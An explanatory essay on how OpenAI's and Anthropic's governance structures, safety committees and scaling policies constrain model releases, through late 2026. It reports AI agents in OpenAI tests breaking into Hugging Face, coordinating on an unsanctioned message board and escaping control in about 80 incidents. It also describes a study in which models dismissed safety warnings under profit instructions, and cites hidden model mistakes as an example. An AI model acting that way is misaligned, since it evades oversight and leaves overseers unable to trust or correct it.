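OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity and needed investors only later. A nonprofit has no owners, so it cannot sell shares. OpenAI therefore created for-profit companies beneath the nonprofit and sold investors a capped share of their profits, while the nonprofit's board kept control of the whole organization.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes how little power OpenAI's nonprofit structure gave investors. Those who had put in billions of dollars could not vote out the nonprofit's board. The directors owed their duties to the nonprofit's charitable purpose, and usually only the directors themselves or a state attorney general can sue to enforce such duties. OpenAI advised investors on its website to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation".

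### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. It said he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors, but gave no example. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took over temporarily. Greg Brockman, the company's president, lost his position as chair and quit the same day.

On Saturday, Microsoft and other investors pressed the board to bring Altman back. On Sunday he went to OpenAI's office to negotiate, but the talks failed. The board then replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch.

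By Monday morning, Microsoft had offered Altman and Brockman jobs running a new AI research group. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who as a director had helped dismiss Altman three days earlier.

Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Of the four directors who had removed him, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* notes that the directors who replaced the board's safety-focused members came mostly from senior positions in government and technology.

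### What the crisis says about formal power

The nonprofit had legal control of the company. Investors had no vote, so they had to persuade the directors to reverse the decision, and the directors could have refused. But if the employees had carried out their threat to leave, the board would have controlled a company with almost no staff. Microsoft's offer made the threat believable, because employees could leave without giving up their work or, probably, much of their pay.

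Stokel-Walker reports that an independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, not a concern about AI safety, had led to the dismissal. We therefore can't tell from the crisis what would happen if a nonprofit board tried to stop a dangerous model. Employees who would not accept an unexplained dismissal might accept a delay if the board showed them a frightening test result. They might also resist it just as strongly, since their shares would lose value either way.

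The board's trust in the chief executive is also hard to separate from safety. Part-time directors who can't rely on what the chief executive tells them can't judge whether the company is being careful, even if no particular model worries them. One former director said the aim of the dismissal was to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission.

The board probably also weakened its position by asking employees to accept the loss of a popular leader without telling them what he had done. A board that expects to use its power one day could prepare by keeping a publishable record of its concerns and finding out which senior staff would stay.

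### The 2025 restructuring

In 2024 OpenAI planned to convert its business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer oversee. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, began a review that October and hired her own lawyers and financial adviser. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI dropped the plan after pressure from Jennings and Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California. It kept the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control of the new corporation. The restructuring took effect in October 2025.

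The foundation received about 26% of the company, worth $130 billion according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Microsoft, employees and other investors own the rest. A 26% stake would not normally give anyone control. The foundation's control comes from a separate class of shares, called Class N, that lets it appoint and remove the company's directors. (Anthropic's Class N shares, confusingly, carry almost no votes.)

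Investors' returns are no longer capped. The nonprofit gave up most of the gains from extraordinary success in return for a share of any success. Suppose the old caps had added up to $1 trillion, and the nonprofit received only what was left after investors reached them. If OpenAI eventually paid out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion under the caps, but would now get $2.6 trillion from a 26% stake. If OpenAI paid out $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the caps, but would now get $260 billion.

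The stake also gives the foundation a financial interest in fast releases, an interest Anthropic's trust does not have. In the earlier example, where a company gains $5 billion by releasing a model three months early, the foundation's share would be $1.3 billion. Its directors could not keep that money, but they could give it to causes they care about.

### The attorneys general's conditions

The attorneys general of Delaware and California had a say in OpenAI's restructuring because OpenAI began as a charity. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there, and OpenAI names all of humanity as its beneficiary. California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets in the state. Each agreed not to object as long as OpenAI met certain conditions.

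The two sets of conditions are nearly the same. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) includes these:

- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them, for as long as it holds the Class N shares. Only its own board can decide to give those shares up.
- The company needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself, or, in most cases, create other shares that vote for directors.
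- On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider stockholders' returns.
- The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, and its senior staff must be available to meet California's officials every quarter.
- The foundation must give California at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the mission or a serious weakening of its Class N rights.

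The condition on safety and security goes further than the balancing that Delaware law requires of public benefit corporations. OpenAI's directors would have to ignore the stockholders' part of that $5 billion when deciding whether a model was safe to release.

They could still find another reason to release it. A director might sincerely believe that a delay would let a less careful competitor take the lead, or that OpenAI needs the revenue to carry out its mission. Both reasons concern the mission, and both favour the decision a profit-minded investor would want. The condition is most useful when directors write down their reasons, because an attorney general can then check whether they simply equated the mission with growth.

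The notice period could give California only three weeks to examine a change of control, while Delaware took more than a year to review OpenAI's plans. The notice must include all the material facts, and California can hire experts at the foundation's expense. But the memorandum does not give the attorney general a veto. If he objected, he would probably have to go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, which the memorandum designates for disputes.

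### From the advisory group to the committee

Suppose OpenAI has finished a model that scores just below the danger threshold in its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards. According to Stokel-Walker, Altman or someone designated to act for him then decides whether the model is safe enough to release.

The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can overrule that decision by requiring further safeguards or halting the release, even if the model is within the company's thresholds. This power matters because the company chooses the thresholds, and no list of tests covers everything. For example, the committee could stop a model that had passed every test if employees had seen it hide mistakes while they used it for their daily work.

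The California memorandum also says the company and the foundation will sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI has not published this contract, so outsiders don't know what happens if the committee fails to respond, or who decides whether something counts as a safety issue. A release clearly counts, but a military contract or a decision to restart a test that went wrong might not.

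OpenAI has not updated its own rules to reflect this arrangement. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign run by lawyers at two nonprofits that had criticised the restructuring, pointed out in September that the Preparedness Framework dated from April 2025. The framework mentioned neither the separate foundation nor the committee's power to stop a model that met the thresholds. A second, weaker document, the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, is the one that exposes OpenAI to penalties under California's SB 53, and it largely covers models released outside the company.

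### When the committee has used its power

Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. He said that its requests for more information had delayed releases many other times, and that nobody had pushed back.

This is the best evidence that the foundation can restrain the company. It is much stronger than anything known about Anthropic's trust. Kolter was under oath, although he was describing his own committee in a lawsuit where OpenAI wanted to show that its nonprofit mattered.

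OpenAI has not disclosed the details needed to judge this evidence. A three-month delay that let a competitor release first would be far stronger evidence than a two-day delay to finish paperwork. Managers might have accepted the delays because they respect the committee, or because its requests were easy to meet. The delays may also have come before the 2025 restructuring, since the committee already had authority over safety in 2024.

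The power to halt a release could not have stopped the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, because the agents that carried it out were running on models in testing. Not For Private Gain lists several warnings OpenAI had before the break-in. A team noticed agents using an unsanctioned message board as early as May. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the cybersecurity tests but advised that stopping them "was not required." On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later OpenAI resumed the tests. The monitors that read a model's written reasoning were not running on those tests.

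The committee's authority covers how OpenAI develops models as well as how it releases them. The committee could have insisted on working monitors before the tests resumed, but only if someone had told it about the problem. OpenAI has not said whether anyone did, though it has said that the committee would oversee the investigation afterwards.

Finding such problems early requires staff as well as authority. The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. It quotes Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testifying that the foundation is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company "ensures safety". Under the California conditions, the company must provide, free of charge, the staff and resources the foundation reasonably needs, and the foundation's board decides any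 disagreement over the amount. The committee could therefore have its own investigators if the foundation's board asked for them.

### How independent the foundation is

Nine of the foundation's eleven directors, including Altman, also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of OpenAI. Replacing the company's directors would take six votes, a simple majority of the foundation's board. The two directors who serve only the foundation would have to persuade four colleagues to act against a board they also sit on.

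One argument for some overlap is that directors who sit on both boards see the company's plans early and have to put the mission first on safety issues in either role. But Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for these directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

Research on older companies supports her concern. Foundations own large businesses in several European countries, and these businesses have done fairly well financially. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, the evidence suggests that keeping foundation directors somewhat separate from the company's managers helps stop the pursuit of profit from overriding other goals. OpenAI has little such separation, except on the committee.

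Kolter serves only on the foundation's board, though he may attend the company's board meetings and receives the information the company's directors get. The conditions required the foundation to appoint, within a year, a second director who serves only on its board. In September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, it appointed Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had been one of Anthropic's first trustees. He also joined the Safety and Security Committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's board.

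*OpenAI Report Card* calls Christiano's appointment the bare minimum and suggests it was a public relations move after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI appointed only as many people as the condition required, but it could have chosen someone far less critical. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also asked the public to judge AI developers by behaviour that outsiders can verify. If he resigned because the committee had overlooked a serious danger, people would probably pay attention.

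Business ties weaken the independence of some other directors. David Vélez and Robin Vince, bank executives who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Taylor runs Sierra, an OpenAI business partner. Altman personally holds stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. The California conditions require most of the company's directors to be independent, but the company's board decides who qualifies as independent.

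Vélez and Vince would have good reason to worry about AI agents that break into banks, but as chief executives of customers, they may find it awkward to block the release of a product that their own companies are waiting for. A stricter rule could bar directors from voting on a release if their companies had a contract that depended on it.

### Musk's lawsuit and the calls to reopen the deal

Elon Musk, an early donor to OpenAI who now owns a competitor, sued Altman and OpenAI in 2024. He claimed they had betrayed the nonprofit's mission by working with Microsoft to make money from OpenAI's technology. Kolter and Taylor testified in the 2026 trial, which also produced evidence about directors' business interests.

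During the trial, EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labour, charitable and civic groups, called on Bonta to reconsider the 2025 agreement because of this evidence (*CA Attorney General Must Revisit His Deal with OpenAI*, 2026). Neither the lawsuit nor the coalition had undone the restructuring by September, when the foundation still held its Class N shares.

The trial gave outsiders information that the conditions had not yet produced. By September the company had not published its first yearly mission report, which was due about a month later. Kolter's two delays became public because a competitor's owner had sued and lawyers could question Kolter under oath. Other companies may never face such a lawsuit, so their safety committees would need to publish such decisions themselves.

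### California's lawsuit

In October 2025, the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* said that Bonta's office had won concessions ensuring that "safety will be prioritized". Thirteen months later, Bonta sued the foundation and the company over the Hugging Face attack. The department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability."

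Bonta brought the case under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the law of public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. He opens the complaint by accusing OpenAI of ignoring its own policies and misleading the public about its safeguards. He did not bring the case as a breach of the 2025 conditions, but his lawyers could still use them as evidence of what OpenAI had promised.

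There are practical reasons to choose these laws. Most of the conditions give the foundation powers, and it would be hard to prove that failing to use a power broke the agreement. The memorandum also sets no penalties. If OpenAI had given California false information, Bonta might be able to withdraw his consent to the restructuring, but undoing the restructuring after investors have relied on it for a year would be drastic.

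Bonta is asking the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, take away any profits from those practices, and charge each defendant $2,500 per violation, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. Each defendant would owe about $200,000 if the court counted only the 80 or so incidents in which OpenAI lost control of its agents during testing, or $2.5 billion if it counted a million misled customers. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order to stop certain tests until monitoring improves could matter more than either sum.

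Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted more than 80 incidents to his office but had disclosed only 27 to the public. He also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced one of those subpoenas at the end of September. The 2025 conditions already required OpenAI to meet his officials regularly and give them timely information about its operations. If Bonta is right, his office did not get the information it needed from those meetings.

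OpenAI has yet to answer these allegations in court. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the company's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office. His complaint has some basis, because Anthropic's and Meta's models have also broken into other organisations' systems during tests. But of the three companies, only OpenAI had promised California to decide safety questions without regard to profit.

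The complaint also quotes a warning about a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control, which it attributes to current and former OpenAI employees. The same words appear in Christiano's statement, so Bonta's suit against the foundation is based partly on a danger that one of its directors has described.

### Amoral drift

Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of public companies to give up their social commitments over time. Stockholders may sell to a bidder who would run the company less responsibly, so managers who want to keep their jobs adopt the more profitable policy before a bidder can. Many directors also wrongly believe that the law requires them to maximise the share price.

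*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* extends the idea to private AI companies. It predicts that pressure from "superstakeholders" will make OpenAI and Anthropic drift towards maximising profit, even though both have reduced their stockholders' power.

OpenAI's changes in 2025 support much of this prediction. Its first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The final plan removed the caps on returns, as investors had demanded. Under the old structure, the nonprofit's directors owed their duty to the mission in every decision, but the rule that directors may consider only the mission now applies just to safety and security. *OpenAI Report Card* adds that OpenAI dropped explicit references to safety from its mission statement and dissolved four safety teams in roughly two years.

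OpenAI also drifted less far than it had planned. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the result "a substantial improvement" on the first proposal, though still contrary to the charity's mission. The foundation kept its power over directors, and the committee's authority to halt a release is now part of a signed agreement with a state. Hart and Zingales expected companies to drift because of market pressure and weak legal limits. Here the market pressure was strong, but two attorneys general enforced the limits.

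Few other companies could rely on the same protection. Jennings and Bonta had authority over the restructuring because OpenAI's assets belonged to a charity. Attorneys general have no such role at companies founded as ordinary corporations or public benefit corporations. Even at OpenAI, the protection depends partly on who holds the two offices, and a future attorney general might care less about AI or more about keeping a large employer in the state.

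OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. If the foundation keeps its Class N shares, a hostile bidder couldn't replace the directors even by buying every share on the market, so the drift that Hart and Zingales described would be much less likely. Employees and suppliers could still apply the kind of pressure that brought Altman back in 2023. The foundation might also face financial pressure, since its stake was worth close to $200 billion by September 2026 and a long safety delay could reduce the money it has to give away.

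## Rules for delaying or stopping a model

A committee of OpenAI's foundation can halt a release, but it has to decide after the company has spent money on the model and promised customers a product. With a rule agreed in advance, a company decides under less pressure what would make it delay or stop a model, before anyone knows which model will meet those conditions or how much a delay will cost.

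### How such a rule works

Suppose a company fears that its models will help amateurs make biological weapons. It picks a test of that ability and a score that it will treat as dangerous. It lists the safeguards that any model above that score must have, such as a filter that blocks 99% of dangerous requests and security strong enough to stop thieves from copying the model. The company tests each model during development. If a model scores above the dangerous level and the filter blocks only 95% of those requests, the company stops work on the model until the filter blocks 99%.

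If a company announces in advance which test score will delay a model, investors can estimate the chance of a delay before they buy shares, and safety experts don't have to argue with the sales team over every model. The rule still depends on the quality of the test. A team that runs the test carelessly will get a low score that understates the risk, so the threshold needs a margin for error.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, tied safeguards to a model's capabilities. Version 2.2 matched "Capability Thresholds" with "Required Safeguards". A model well short of the thresholds could stay under the ordinary standard, while a model that passed one needed stricter protection. If Anthropic could not put the stricter safeguards in place immediately, it promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", which left room for judgement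 about what was acceptable.

### Who measures and who decides at Anthropic

Anthropic's own staff do most of the testing. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), the company's Frontier Red Team checks each model before release for abilities that could help cyberattackers. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, then make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is good enough and whether the company's plans for the model are acceptable. The chief executive is also responsible for the company's revenue.

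Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve a risk report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose. Competition makes this argument tempting, so it is sensible to require approval for it. A chief executive who argues instead that the model is safe doesn't need their approval under this rule.

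According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the policy requires an outside review only if the model is "highly capable", which is a very high bar, and Anthropic considers its own report significantly redacted. In April 2026, Anthropic also gave the trust the right to approve the company's choice of reviewers and to request a review without first persuading the managers that one is needed.

In an ordinary case, though, the trustees could oppose a release only through the directors they elect. Sharma asks how the company would settle such a disagreement, and who makes sure it gets the required approvals before going ahead.

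Outside shareholders could help enforce the trust agreement in court only if they held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and throughout the lawsuit. At Anthropic's value after its first day of trading, they would probably need more than $100 billion of stock.

### How twelve companies' frameworks compare

Other companies' frameworks are vaguer still. Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI (2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve AI companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and published a reason for each of the 780 scores.

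The governance criteria cover who makes decisions, who checks them and what the company tells outsiders. The median company scored 20% on these criteria, but a company that matched the best of the twelve on each one would have scored 75%. That gap was wider than in any other part of the assessment, so companies could improve their governance a great deal by copying one another.

Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Anthropic scored 75% for having a senior executive in charge of risk, while the median company scored zero. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Most frameworks described a pause with phrases such as "may consider" and did not make clear who made the final decision or held a veto.

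These scores measure written frameworks, so a careful company may score badly if its framework is vague. The researchers acknowledge that they checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and that scoring involved judgement. The criteria are based on a standard that one of them, Siméon Campos, helped develop, so companies that manage risk differently may also score badly. The scores predate Anthropic's changes in February 2026.

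Vague wording also gives companies a legal advantage. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, which is little compared with the $5 billion at stake in the earlier example of an early release. A company that has promised only to consider a pause can hardly violate that promise, so modest fines may discourage companies from making firm promises more than they push companies to keep them.

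### Anthropic drops its promise to stop

According to Semafor, Anthropic's earlier policy committed the company to stop training a model that crossed a certain threshold unless it could be sure the model would be safe. Version 3.0 of the policy, which Anthropic published on 24 February 2026, dropped this commitment to pause unilaterally (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic's main reason for the new policy was competition. It argues in the policy that if one careful developer stopped while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. PC Gamer quotes this passage and a remark by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Firstpost, Anthropic also blamed politics, saying that governments had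 turned towards competitiveness and economic growth while safety discussions had made little progress at the US federal level.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the whole industry should do from what Anthropic will do alone. The company publishes a roadmap of its safety goals, along with regular risk reports. GovAI points out that Anthropic can use a report to warn that the industry as a whole poses an unacceptable danger, even if it decides to continue.

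Many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some now consider any AI company's safety commitments worthless, because they had little reason to expect other companies to bind themselves if the one best known for caution would not. Some critics also recalled Anthropic employees telling them that the policy, unlike the company's vaguer statements, was a commitment they should hold it to.

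A promise to stop is useful only when stopping would hurt the company, and stopping hurts most when rivals are moving fast. Anthropic must have known it would have rivals when it made this promise in 2023. It gave up the promise less than nine months before it met one of the thresholds in its new policy.

One reasonable defence is that if Anthropic was going to break the promise under pressure, it was better for everyone to find out early, while governments still had time to make their own rules. Another is that stopping unilaterally could make the world more dangerous if less careful companies took over. But outsiders can't test whether they would, and any other frontier developer could make the same argument.

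The change also helped investors. Under the old rule, a failed test could have kept the next model off the market indefinitely. People who bought shares in November 2026 faced less of that risk.

### A threshold met by expectation

In November Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet the threshold under Anthropic's policy. One is to build a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for the pace of improvement to double, so that a year brings as much progress as two years would have brought before. Automation must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

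The policy applies if Anthropic observes or expects such a doubling, and the company's 10 November filing was based on an expected doubling. A day earlier, the company had written that it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the filing concerns where the research is heading, while the earlier statement concerns a single model.

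Basing a safety rule on forecasts makes sense because a company that waits for proof may apply its safeguards too late. By the time test scores show that progress has sped up, the research behind those scores is already over. Anthropic admitted in an earlier version of the filing that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards.

The drawback is that forecasts are harder to check. METR had measured past acceleration from Anthropic's data, but Anthropic did not let it publish the forecasts for future models. The filing does not name the models it refers to or give a date. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so until then at least, the public had learned of an important safety decision from a document written for people buying shares.

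Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop. It triggered plans for more safety work:

- recording critical AI development and using AI to look for threats from insiders, both human and AI
- ambitious research on security
- systematic tests of the models' alignment, including by examining their inner workings
- better internal testing of the safeguards against misuse.

Anthropic's more demanding measures are only recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" on its own. Crossing the threshold still triggers a required response, but that response no longer includes a halt, as it did in the earlier policy.

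### The delay of November 2026

Twenty days later, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had nevertheless delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the explanation that Anthropic had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

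Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its filters against misuse, but it kept selling its existing models. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), the company moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to safety work, which over six weeks amounts to more than 11 person-years.

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company will also experiment with waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable. The delay is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

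This is better evidence of restraint than anything in the October prospectus, in which Mowshowitz found no willingness to slow down alone. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project think the delay will achieve much less. In their model, it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*), probably mainly because Anthropic's other research continues. Its staff can keep testing ideas on smaller models, with help from AI, and use what they learn when the large training run begins in January. The forecasters think their model slightly underestimates the delay's effect. They also favour a much longer pause, so they had some reason to find this one inadequate.

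The forecasters expect the 14-day wait to have a larger effect than the training delay, although the wait is shorter, because it applies to every new frontier model and the training delay happens only once. They estimate that if Anthropic kept up the wait throughout a period of rapid self-improvement, it would push back the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants a law that would set the wait at 60 to 90 days. The forecasters estimate that this would push back the automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

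These figures measure only lost speed. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to protect its next model from theft, the delay could be worth far more than three days. Outsiders have no published standard for judging whether the company has done enough by January, though Amodei said he would extend the delay if necessary.

One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next few weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that faking a pause would be risky after such a public announcement, because someone inside the company would probably expose it. An embedded evaluator could settle whether the pause was real by comparing the company's plans for computing power from before and after the decision to pause.

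Managers also chose this delay themselves, and no rule required it. Kahn (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, which was likewise an event that no threshold had anticipated. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing". Investors also have reason to want that, since they can plan for a rule more easily than for a chief executive's change of mind.

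### Why the share price doesn't show approval

By 4 December, Anthropic's shares were about 45% above the $83 offer price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). This does not necessarily mean that investors approved of the delay.

But the offer price is a poor starting point, because the shares moved a lot before anyone announced a delay. They opened at $111.50 on 19 November (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*), and someone who bought then had gained only about 8% by 4 December. By the end of the first day, the gain over the offer price had shrunk to 17% (The Irish Times, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing*). The shares fell below $83 the following week.

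The share price on the morning of the announcement is more relevant. It rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on 30 November, according to a Reuters report cited in Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026). The rise has several possible explanations. Investors may have liked the delay, been relieved that it was short, or hoped that the laws Amodei proposed would slow Anthropic's competitors. OpenAI also proposed industry-wide limits that day, which could have moved the price. The shares gained more than $20 over the rest of the week, but there was other news by then, including a report in the same Fortune article that OpenAI's revenue had barely grown in two months.

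Shareholders did not vote on the delay, and if they had, the founders' voting control would probably have decided the result. Shareholders who disliked the delay could sell their shares to people who didn't mind it. Anthropic also kept selling its current products during the delay, so any cost will appear later, if at all. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had noted in September that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale itself.

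The price is evidence against the fear that any announced delay would drive investors away. To learn more, we would need to see a delay that made the company miss a revenue target. Sharma suggests preparing for one before every launch by asking the chief financial officer to model a 90-day delay, including its effect on computing bills, promises to customers, cash and executives' pay. If the company could not survive those 90 days, its right to pause would be of little use.

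### Getting warnings to the people who decide

A stopping rule also fails if nobody tells the decision-makers that a model has crossed the threshold. Employees may hesitate to report bad news that could delay a launch and lower the value of their shares. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy therefore included a process for staff to report violations anonymously.

AI models may now also filter the news, because they do more and more of Anthropic's research. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, September 2026) reports an experiment on how models handle warnings when their instructions mention profit.

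In an experiment by So, eight AI models worked as assistants at a fictional manufacturer with $85 million in revenue. Each model read one of three documents containing a borderline warning. In one, workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, but the safety coordinator noted that the number was still below the level at which the company had to report them. The other documents also included a reassuring explanation from an in-house expert.

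So's study compared three sets of instructions. The first mentioned no business objective. The second told the model to maximise profitability, but said it would be judged both on raising serious problems and on leaving routine ones alone. The third gave the same objective and listed the costs of missing a serious problem and of raising a routine one. The study ran each combination 50 times, for a total of 3,600 trials. A panel of three AI models, one of which was also among the eight tested, classified the answers.

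For borderline warnings, the basic profit instruction increased the share of answers that dismissed the risk by 6.8 percentage points and reduced the share that recommended telling the board from 74.4% to 60.5%. More than 99% of the models' written reasoning acknowledged the danger, but the instruction made the models more likely to use profit as a reason to dismiss it. Listing the consequences of both mistakes reduced the effect only slightly.

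A follow-up tested other objectives on four models. Telling the models to pursue safety alone made almost no difference to how often they dismissed risks, while telling them to pursue both profit and safety raised dismissals by 6.4 points. That increase narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance, but it suggests that adding "safety" to a profit objective may not cancel the profit objective's effect.

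Two of the eight models shifted by more than 15 points, while three, including Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, hardly changed. When a danger was obvious, every model reported it regardless of its instructions. All eight are well behind the best models of late 2026, which might do better or worse.

The experiment also doesn't show whether the profit instruction made the models' judgement worse, because So chose cases in which a competent reviewer could go either way. Some of the warnings that models sent to the board when they had no profit instruction may have wasted the board's time. Nobody has shown that a frontier developer gives profit instructions to the models that screen its safety results.

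Even so, precautions against this take little effort. A company can leave business objectives out of the instructions for any model that handles safety warnings. It can have a person check a random sample of the warnings the model dismissed. It can also give the board's safety committee access to the original results as well as the summaries.

To guard against people ignoring warnings, Sharma adds that anyone who overrides a safeguard should have to sign their name and record their reasons before the release. The company should also decide in advance what happens to a manager who bypasses the rules.

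### Why a company may lose by stopping alone

Suppose Anthropic believes that the arrival of very powerful AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic leads, but only 60% if a less careful rival does. If stopping would hand the lead to the rival, it would lower the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post used roughly these figures to defend Anthropic's refusal to stop alone.

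A short delay is different because the company might keep its lead. Suppose it would use the time to raise its own 80% to 82%. The delay is then worthwhile if the chance of losing the lead is below about 9%. With these invented figures, a company could sensibly agree to a six-week delay but refuse a year-long stop.

Every company can consider itself more careful than its competitors. If OpenAI and Anthropic each believe the other would be less careful, neither will stop, even if both would prefer that every company stopped.

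In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which describes "intense competitive pressure" on each company and country not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research.

A global pause would need proof that everyone had slowed. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic set this condition. It also quotes Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, who doubted that the company's call was genuine and thought Amodei wanted to continue at full speed. The November delay is some evidence against his view, though not much if it lasts only a few days.

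In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He believes that the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland replies that making them that small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China. They disagree mostly about how hard alignment is. American companies could slow down together and stay ahead if solving alignment took one extra year of work, but not if it took ten.

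### Limits agreed by the industry

On the same day as Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure. Perplexity reflects how well a model predicts text it has not seen.

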